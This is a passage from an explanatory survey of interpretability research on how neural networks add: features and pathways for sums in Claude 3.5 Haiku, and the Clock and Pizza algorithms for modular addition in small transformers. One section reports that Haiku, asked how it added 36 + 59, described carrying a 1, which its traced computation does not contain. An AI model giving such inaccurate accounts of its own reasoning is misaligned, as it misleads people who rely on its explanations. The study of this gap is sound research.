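It is hard to tell what a feature responds to by reading text that activates it. Features for small sums are easier to interpret because every sum can be tested. The researchers gave Haiku prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and Haiku got every one right. For each feature active at the "=" sign, they drew what Anthropic's papers call an operand plot, the same kind of two-number map that Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons.

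Each type of rule produces a different shape on the plot. A feature that responds to a first number near 36 produces a band parallel to one axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 produces a lattice of 200 separate points that repeats every ten steps. For addition problems in this range, the plot is a complete description of the feature.

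Without the plots, the researchers had only text examples, and they thought the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the text. They also had trouble telling apart features that track size at different levels of precision.

### Two routes to 95

Features on the two numbers represent each one in several ways, including its exact value, last digit and approximate size. Attention heads carry this information to the "=" sign, where the graph splits into pathways.

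The rough pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The numbers in these labels are approximate, so they do not add up exactly.

The precise pathway computes the last digit of the sum. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for "add something ending in 9", which feeds a lookup feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup feature activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5", so it works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit additions.

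The estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next nearest is 85, which is 7 away. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the nearest one is always correct if the estimate is off by less than 5. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

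The two-route description is a simplification. Ameisen and colleagues identify a third pathway, whose precision falls between that of the other two, and a feature for sums ending in 95 that combines the pathways' results. A few features fit neither route. One promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, 360 and multiples of 100, whatever the sum. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

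These findings agree with the neuron study and add the connections it did not trace. Features for the input numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for properties of the sum, which feed more precise features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call this a "Graph of Heuristics" instead of a bag. They also examined the fixed weights between all the features that respond to these 10,000 sums, and most connections followed the same pattern.

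### Why lookup features are necessary

A feature that detects "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two numbers would seem simpler than a separate feature for each pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network of this kind cannot have one. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Let c(6) be what a first number ending in 6 contributes to the total, and d(9) what a second number ending in 9 contributes. If the feature fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, then

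c(6) + d(9) and c(7) + d(8)

both exceed the threshold. But these two totals together contain the same four terms as

c(6) + d(8) and c(7) + d(9).

At least one of the second pair must also exceed the threshold, so the feature would fire for 6 + 8, which ends in 4, or for 7 + 9, which ends in 6.

Two steps solve the problem. The first uses a separate lookup feature for each pair of digits, and the second adds up the lookup features that give the same result. Five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. The researchers found that the "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from the lookup features for pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Ordinary neurons also apply a threshold to a sum, so the same argument applies to them. One would therefore expect an intermediate step in any model with this architecture, even if it doesn't divide neatly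 into pairs of digits.

### Suppressing one pathway at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph against Haiku by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values while the model computed 36 + 59.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6", on the first number | 98, with high confidence |
| "ends in 9", on the second number | 91 |
| lookup feature for endings 6 and 9 | spread over a range of about 5 |
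| feature for sums ending in 95 | spread over a wider band |

The 98 has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as though the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits.

The better evidence for parallel pathways comes from suppressing features. Suppressing the last-digit features on either number shut down the whole precise pathway but left the feature for "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did the reverse. If Haiku computed the answer in a single chain of steps, suppressing an early step should have affected every later one.

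Some of this agreement was guaranteed. With attention held fixed, suppressing a feature must change the features it feeds directly, because Lindsey and colleagues calculated the graph's arrows from the same weights. They also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the range with the largest effect. They consider the effects on the model's output the most important test, since the method does not guarantee those.

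### The same feature in star tables and journal citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active not only in arithmetic exercises but also in several kinds of document with no written-out addition problem. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. The earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by roughly 9,000 a row, from 26,880 in one row to 35,820 in the next.

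The most surprising cases were academic citations. A patent text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication next. The journal was founded in 1960 and published one volume a year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction contained five features that also appear in plain sums. It also contained two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for journals founded in years ending in 0.

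Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit came from the lookup feature. The feature affected the output mainly through the later features for the sum. A test such as the logit lens, which measures only the tokens a feature directly promotes, would therefore have underestimated its importance.

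This is stronger evidence of generality than the finding that Llama models share neurons between symbols, code and word problems, because those prompts all asked for a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition and how it finds the two numbers to add.

### Sums inside larger sums

In all of these examples, the sum is the next thing to write. In a longer calculation, it may be only an intermediate step, and a rule that simply promotes the sum would promote a wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27.

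In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects. They raise the logit of 9 by default, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. The lookup features therefore play the same basic role in both cases, and features for the type of expression influence how the model uses the result. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph suggests a general strategy, and a single expression can't support a much stronger claim.

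A bag of rules that only add points to candidate answers could not easily do this, because the network has to hold the 9 as an intermediate value without outputting it.

### What Haiku answers when asked how it added

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to give 36 + 59 in one word, then to explain briefly how it got 95. Haiku answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as when the prompt contained only the sum.

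The explanation is partly right, since the lookup feature supplies the result of adding 6 and 9, but the graph contains no step that carries a 1 or adds the tens digits exactly. The suppression results are weaker evidence against carrying than they might seem, because column addition would also carry a 1 and give 98 if 9 replaced 6. The stronger evidence is that the "near 92" feature survived damage to the last-digit pathway, because in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the units. A sharper test would swap the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 6 and 0. Column addition would then have nothing to carry and would give 86, while the parallel pathways should give 96, the number nearest 92 that ends in 6.

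Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, nearly all of which describe carrying. But it learns to add by having its weights adjusted to make its answers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that nothing in training shows the model how to do the sum internally. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore a poor way to find out, at least for mental arithmetic.

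### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

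Error nodes sometimes hide the part of a computation we want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find what had triggered the refusal. The addition graph is much clearer, but it also has error nodes, and any pathway through them would be missing from the explanation.

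The graphs also don't explain attention. The addition graph shows that information about 36 and 59 reaches the "=" sign, but not why the attention heads read from those tokens. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, introduces a way to break down attention too.

For a smaller 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the replacement model predicts the effects of disturbing the real one. The predictions were reasonable one layer after the disturbance but became much worse over many layers. The smaller model had the same families of addition features as Haiku, though they were less precise, and it got 98.6 per cent of the 10,000 sums right.

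Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku, so independent checks depend on open models. Tools that Anthropic released, described in its *Open source circuit tracing*, made these checks possible. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by five research organisations, describe replications on small models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. Many of the original findings held up, such as a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin when the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues obtained similar results for one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using raw neurons instead of a transcoder, which suggests that the findings do not all depend on the transcoder. Grouping by hand has also become less necessary, because *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups neurons by which words of the prompt drive them and which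 outputs they raise. Its groups for the Dallas question include recognisable ones for Texas and for "say Austin".

The closest replication on a numerical task involves comparing numbers rather than adding them. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers at the company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and examined how the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found a mixture of heuristics. Some features fire only for start years close to 11 and promote larger numbers. Others promote large numbers whatever the start year, which is often wrong but better than chance. One promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task.

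Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of this fragmentation comes from the transcoder. Training it to use few features at once favours narrow ones, and may break a smooth structure into many separate pieces. They have the same doubt about rhymes. To complete a rhyme with "bent", a model seems to use separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", but the transcoder may have split a single feature into several. The 6-and-9 feature covers 200 sums, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, overstates how narrow it is by describing each sum as having its own lookup feature. Still, the choice of tool affects how finely the computation appears to divide, and it may explain why these graphs contain lookup features where other researchers find numbers arranged on circles.

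## How do small networks do modular addition, by a clock or by a pizza?

The clearest cases of numbers arranged on circles come from networks that are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and learn only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check them all. The network saw 30 per cent of the sums during training and eventually got nearly all the others right, which it could not have done by memorising a table.

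Nanda and colleagues studied the weights and concluded that the network turns addition into rotation. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

### Adding two angles

The Clock has three steps.

1. Place both numbers on a circle. The embedding turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b into (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is the number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.
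2. Add the two angles, which gives the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
3. Score each candidate answer c by how close its own point lies to that one:

logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c and a + b differ by a multiple of p. To add 8 and 6 on a clock of 12 with k = 1, the Clock adds 240 and 180 degrees to get 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.87, and candidate 8, directly opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

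Step 2 is the hard one, because the network stores coordinates and not angles. It has to work out the coordinates of the sum from those of the two numbers:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 8 and 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. Both formulas multiply a value computed from a by a value computed from b. Most operations in a transformer only add, but attention can multiply, because a head calculates a weight from the tokens and multiplies what it copies by that weight. In the modulo-113 network, the attention heads and the MLP each do part of this multiplication.

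Step 3 is easier because it is only a weighted sum. The score cos w(a+b−c) equals cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc, and for any given candidate c, cos wc and sin wc are constants that the network's output weights can hold.

A single circle could identify the answer, but with 113 numbers on it, the right answer would score only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than its nearest neighbour. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. A candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 on the k = 14 circle, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1, but −0.99 on the k = 35 circle. The five cosine waves reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

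Adding up these scores resembles a bag of heuristics because several weak signals combine into a clear one. It differs in that every circle applies the same formula to every pair of numbers, so we can state the whole procedure in a few lines and prove that it works.

### The evidence from the modulo-113 network

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the logits of all 113 candidates on all 12,769 sums. The fit explained 95 per cent of the variance. When they replaced the network's own logits with the fitted sum, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 per cent that the formula leaves out was slightly harmful. (The loss is the error measure that training reduces, and both values are very small.)

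They also ablated frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing all the others cut it by 70 per cent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

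These tests describe the MLP's inputs and outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that the analysis did not explain how the MLP's neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

For about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the sums it saw. Over the next 8,000 epochs, it formed a rotation circuit alongside the memorised sums but still did poorly on unseen sums. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

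To track this hidden change, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five key frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training sums. A memorised table is spread over all the frequencies, so removing five barely affects it, whereas a rotation depends on those five. The loss after removal began to rise at around epoch 1,400, long before the jump in accuracy. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

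So the small network moved from a table to an algorithm. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues instead found that heuristics built up gradually, although they could not examine the model's earliest training.

### Averaging two points

Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks always arrive at the Clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, while Model A has all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its heads cannot use them to multiply and can do little more than add the two numbers' vectors. Both models learned to place the numbers on circles and solved the task perfectly, but Model A used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

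1. Place both numbers on a circle, as the Clock does.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies at an angle of w(a+b)/2, or directly opposite that angle, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.
3. Double the midpoint's angle while keeping its distance, and score each candidate as the Clock does:

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The MLP can double the angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and its neurons can easily produce absolute values.

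On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 2 o'clock.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints for 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 lie towards 1 o'clock, at 30 degrees, but the midpoint for 8 + 6 lies towards 7 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, and doubling takes both ends of that line to 60 degrees. The twelve answers divide the face into 24 slices of 15 degrees each, with two opposite slices for each answer.

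The Pizza fails on 8 + 2. These numbers are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which belongs to no slice. The sums 7 + 1 and 9 + 3 have the same midpoint, although the three answers differ (10, 8 and 12). In the formula, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the cosine of 90 degrees, which is 0, so every candidate answer scores 0. The Clock still works because it adds the angles: 240 + 60 = 300 degrees, or 10 o'clock.

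| Candidate's distance from the right answer | Clock, both sums | Pizza, 8 + 6 | Pizza, 8 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 6 hours | −1.00 | −0.87 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two points' coordinates contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| does not depend on one particular arrangement of neurons. They therefore identify the Pizza by this pattern in the logits rather than by its exact circuit.

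### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared the two models in three ways. Model A is the Pizza network and Model B is the Clock network throughout, but the opening sentence of the paper's fourth section swaps the labels by mistake.

The first comparison uses the gradient of a logit with respect to each input number's embedding, which describes how the logit would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction. The Pizza starts by adding the two points, so moving a's point has the same effect as moving b's. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of a, b and c, and it equals 100 per cent when the gradients always point the same way. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent.

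This rules out the Clock for Model A, but it is weaker evidence for the Pizza in particular. Because Model A's attention is constant, its MLP receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, so almost anything it computed would have symmetric gradients.

The second comparison, distance irrelevance, measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two numbers. In the Pizza, this logit is higher when the numbers lie close together on the circle, while in the Clock their distance makes no difference. Zhong and colleagues group all the sums by a − b, calculate the standard deviation of the right answer's logit within each group, average these values, and divide by the standard deviation over all sums. The result is 0 if the difference between the numbers completely determines the logit, and close to 1 if it has no influence. They give 0 to 0.4 as the typical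 range for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. They use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

The third comparison fits both formulas directly to Model A's logits. The researchers first kept only the two directions of the embedding that contain one circle, a procedure they call circle isolation, and then compared the resulting logits with each formula's predictions. For each of the model's three main circles (k = 17, 3 and 44), the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

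The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and their correlation over all possible angles is 0.90. The Clock formula would therefore explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the figure of 75 per cent doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

### How several circles cover the blind spots

Because 59 is odd, no two of the numbers from 0 to 58 lie exactly opposite each other, so the Pizza's scores are never exactly zero. But for nearly opposite pairs, the scores are so small that slight imprecision in the weights can swamp them. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. With its three main circles, Model A got 91.4 per cent right, while Model B, the Clock network, got every sum right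 with three circles.

Take any two numbers with a difference of 26. On the first circle they are almost as far apart as possible, but on the other two they are closer together:

| Circle | Steps between the two numbers, out of 59 | Factor \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 29 | 0.03 |
| k = 3 | 19 | 0.53 |
| k = 44 | 23 | 0.34 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer beats the next best candidate by only 0.00015. Adding the scores from all three circles with equal weight raises the margin to about 0.07, nearly 500 times as much. Model A therefore has a reason to use several circles that does not apply to the Clock, whose circles have narrow margins but no inputs on which the margin nearly disappears.

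Zhong and colleagues found that Model A also had a more direct remedy. Each of its three main circles has a partner on which the numbers go round twice as fast, so two numbers on opposite sides of the main circle land on the same spot of the partner. On the clock of 12, the partner circle places 2 at 120 degrees and 8 at 480 degrees, which is the same position. Their midpoint is also at 120 degrees, as far from the centre as a midpoint can be. This is directly opposite 300 degrees, the position of 10 on the main circle. If the network reverses the sign of the partner circle's scores, the correct answer, 10, gets the highest score.

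Zhong and colleagues call these circles accompanying pizzas. They contribute little to the finished network. On their own they reach 16.7 per cent accuracy, and removing them lowers the full network's accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. The three main circles also remained in the test that gave 91.4 per cent above, but that test deleted all the minor directions of the embedding too, and these seem to help with difficult pairs.

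Zhong and colleagues found that a partner circle mattered more in another constant-attention network, which they examined after only 600 epochs of training. Removing the circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. They conjecture that partner circles form early to cover the blind spots and that weight decay then prunes them.

Yip and colleagues found that doubled frequencies had a larger effect. They studied one constant-attention network in detail and checked their main findings on 150 more. Most neurons in these networks have a main frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency. The weaker one adds to the right answer's logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite. In the network studied in detail, this correction was strong enough that the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against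 0.86. When they counted only the part of the logits that comes from taking absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85.

The doubled frequencies may have survived in Yip and colleagues' networks because they were trained with a weight decay of 0.01, which puts much less pressure on a network to prune a minor component than the value of 2 that Zhong and colleagues used. The two papers also measured different things, since the 99 per cent fit for Model A came from one circle at a time, not the complete network.

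This result weakens one argument that the modulo-113 network uses a Clock. If a network that averages points can produce logits that match the Clock formula at 0.98, then a 95 per cent fit to that formula does not prove that a network adds angles. The frequency ablations don't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza either, because a Pizza also relies on a few frequencies. Telling them apart requires evidence about how the network combines the two numbers, such as the gradient comparison.

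### Attention and width

To find out what pushes a network towards one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between Model A and Model B. They introduced a number α, the attention rate, and calculated each attention weight as

weight used = α × learned weight + (1 − α) × 1

Setting α = 1 gives Model B's ordinary attention, and α = 0 gives Model A's constant attention. They then trained many one-layer transformers with attention rates chosen at random between 0 and 1, and analyzed only those that learned circles and solved every validation sum.

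At a width of 128 (the length of the residual stream vector), the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. In a second set of runs, with widths from 32 to 512, wider networks switched at higher attention rates. The boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line.

*The Clock and the Pizza* proposes that each algorithm depends on a different part of the network. The Clock needs attention to multiply, while the Pizza needs only linear layers and absolute values. Widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so greater width favours the Pizza. A wide enough network might therefore learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention. After several attempts, training at a width of 1,024 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent, which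 meets the paper's definition of a Pizza. Because it took several attempts, this outcome seems possible at that width but not reliable.

Some networks scored between the two types, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The distinction can also blur during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared.

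The results held up when Zhong and colleagues used a different activation function, gave the two numbers separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. How the network receives the two numbers mattered more. They also trained simple networks without attention, some of which add the two embeddings while others place them side by side as one longer vector. The most Pizza-like networks added the embeddings and then applied two ReLU layers (layers that turn negative values into zero) instead of one. Those with the embeddings side by side had very high distance irrelevance, as Clocks do, and more often had no circles. Their logit patterns looked similar but not identical to the Clock's, and the paper leaves them for future work. So a network without attention can avoid the Pizza's pattern if it doesn't have to add the two embeddings first.

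### Networks without circles

The comparison of Clocks and Pizzas covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They measured how closely the main directions of each network's embedding follow cosine waves, and called a network circular if it scored at least 99.5 per cent. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed. In deeper networks the share was smaller still:

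| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In some of the other networks, the numbers lie along a line once rearranged, and in others they trace a looping curve in three dimensions. These networks also got every validation sum right, but Zhong and colleagues did not work out how they add.

The threshold is strict, and a network that uses circles could fail it if one of its first four directions is noisy, so the true share of networks that rely on circles may be higher than the table suggests. Even so, the figures are a reason to be careful with claims about small networks in general, because most of these networks got the right answers in ways that nobody in the study identified.

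### Doubts about the metrics

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, repeated the two measurements, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, on newly trained networks. They computed gradient symmetricity over every possible combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. Gradient symmetricity separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention better than distance irrelevance did, but the two groups overlapped on both metrics. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range of scores.

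The scores may overlap because the metrics are poor at detecting the algorithm, or because some networks with ordinary attention are not Clocks, as the 1,024-wide Pizza shows can happen. Comparing scores by architecture cannot separate these possibilities, because it assumes that the type of attention determines which algorithm a network uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the more radical view, also presented in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that networks classed as Clocks and those classed as Pizzas carry out the same algorithm.

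## Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm or two?

The argument for a single algorithm starts from what the neurons receive. McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, two teams with the same lead authors, found that in both kinds of network the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to a sum of two waves:

input = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

Here w is the frequency of the neuron's circle, and φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, constants that set the values of a and b at which each wave peaks. They call such a neuron simple. In a Clock whose attention did all the multiplying, neurons would instead receive a single wave in the sum, cos(w(a+b) + φ). Finding simple neurons in a network is therefore a reason to doubt that it is a Clock.

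### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues compare the work of these neurons to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On a clock of 12, suppose the problem is 8 + 6. The two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 0 when divided by 3, and these add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. They leave remainders of 0 and 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number because 12 is the product of 3 and 4, which share no divisor greater than 1, and the same holds for any modulus that splits into factors in this way. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced lists a coset.

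On a 12-hour clock, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 form a coset. A wave that repeats every 3 hours has the same height at all four, so a neuron with the right phase and threshold fires only when the answer is one of them. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this whenever the modulus had suitable factors, which a prime such as 59 does not. With a modulus of 66, networks did favour frequencies that fit it exactly. But a network often learned only one of these, alongside others that fit no coset, and neurons behaved much the same with either kind of frequency.

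They therefore loosened the definition. When the numbers 0 to 58 go round a circle 17 times, each number sits 17/59 of a turn past the one before. Seven of these steps make two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, and the order round the circle is 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours, such as 23, 30, 37, 44 and 51. A neuron that peaks at 37 responds slightly less to 30 and 44, and even less to 23 and 51.

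The same reordering lets researchers compare neurons with different frequencies. The activation of a neuron on this circle oscillates rapidly when the inputs are listed in order from 0 to 58, but it traces one slow wave when they are listed as 0, 7, 14 and so on. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping. They fixed b at 5 and plotted one neuron from a network without attention, one from a Pizza network and one from a Clock network. After remapping, the three plots have the same shape.

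That comparison is weak evidence because a true Clock neuron would pass the same test. With b fixed at 5, the Clock's wave in the sum, cos(w(a+5) + φ), is also a single wave in a. Better evidence comes from fitting waves to neurons over all pairs of inputs, in networks with one to four layers and many training settings. Simple waves fitted the first layer well in every architecture. In networks without attention, the researchers could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed terms in cos(w(a+b)), the wave that a Clock computes.

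From these fits they propose one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network picks a few frequencies, gives each a group of neurons whose phases cover different approximate cosets, and adds up the scores. The number of frequencies it needs depends on the logarithm of the modulus n. If the scores are sums of m cosines with random frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other candidate by more than δm, provided that

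m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this requires 5 frequencies when n is 59, 6 when it is 113, and 8 when it is 1,130. The number of frequencies in the trained Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

One exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which has a separate input for each number and learns all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces these to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

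The theorem also leaves out the difference between Clock and Pizza. It assumes that each circle scores candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's formula. A Pizza's scores have an extra factor that shrinks them when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. McCracken and colleagues accept that such differences exist. They compare their template to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute its parts. So they claim that the networks share a strategy, which is compatible with there being two circuits.

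### A torus, a disc and a circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a stronger claim, about the shapes inside the networks. One number on a circle has one angle, so a pair of numbers has two, and all possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition maps each point on the torus to the point on a single circle whose angle is the sum of the two. They propose that every architecture in their study approximates this map, and that the architectures differ only in the shapes the pairs form inside the network.

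The phases determine the shape. Take all the neurons that share a frequency, and suppose that each has the same phase φ for both numbers. Then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

Every neuron in the group therefore depends only on the two quantities in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of numbers they fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the group depends on four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These determine both angles, so the pairs form a torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together reduces the four quantities to two, which flattens the torus into the disc.

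They tested this on four architectures, all adding modulo 59. In each, they measured how many directions were needed to describe the input to one group of neurons. The Pizza and Clock networks were ones that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published.

| Architecture | How the two numbers combine | Directions needed | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, embeddings added | by addition | 2, covering over 99% of the variance | disc |
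| Constant attention ("Pizza") | by addition | 2, covering over 99% | disc |
| Ordinary attention ("Clock") | by learned attention | 2, covering over 99% | disc |
| No attention, embeddings side by side | separate weights for each number | 4, covering about 25% each | torus |

The third row is surprising because nobody had reported a disc in a Clock network. That network's neurons also fired most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza network.

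To check that the published networks were typical, the researchers trained many more (703 according to the main text, 703 of each architecture according to the appendix) and recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron fire most. If a neuron has equal phases, a and b should be close in that pair after remapping. They then compared architectures with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 0.02 to 0.03 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of these and the network with embeddings side by side.

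The researchers also used software to identify the shape of a cloud of points by counting its holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. They tested 100 networks of each type at each depth from one to three layers. Networks with either kind of attention mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles afterwards, while the side-by-side networks went straight from a torus to a circle. For some networks, the software reported a disc even at the output, where there should be a circle, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

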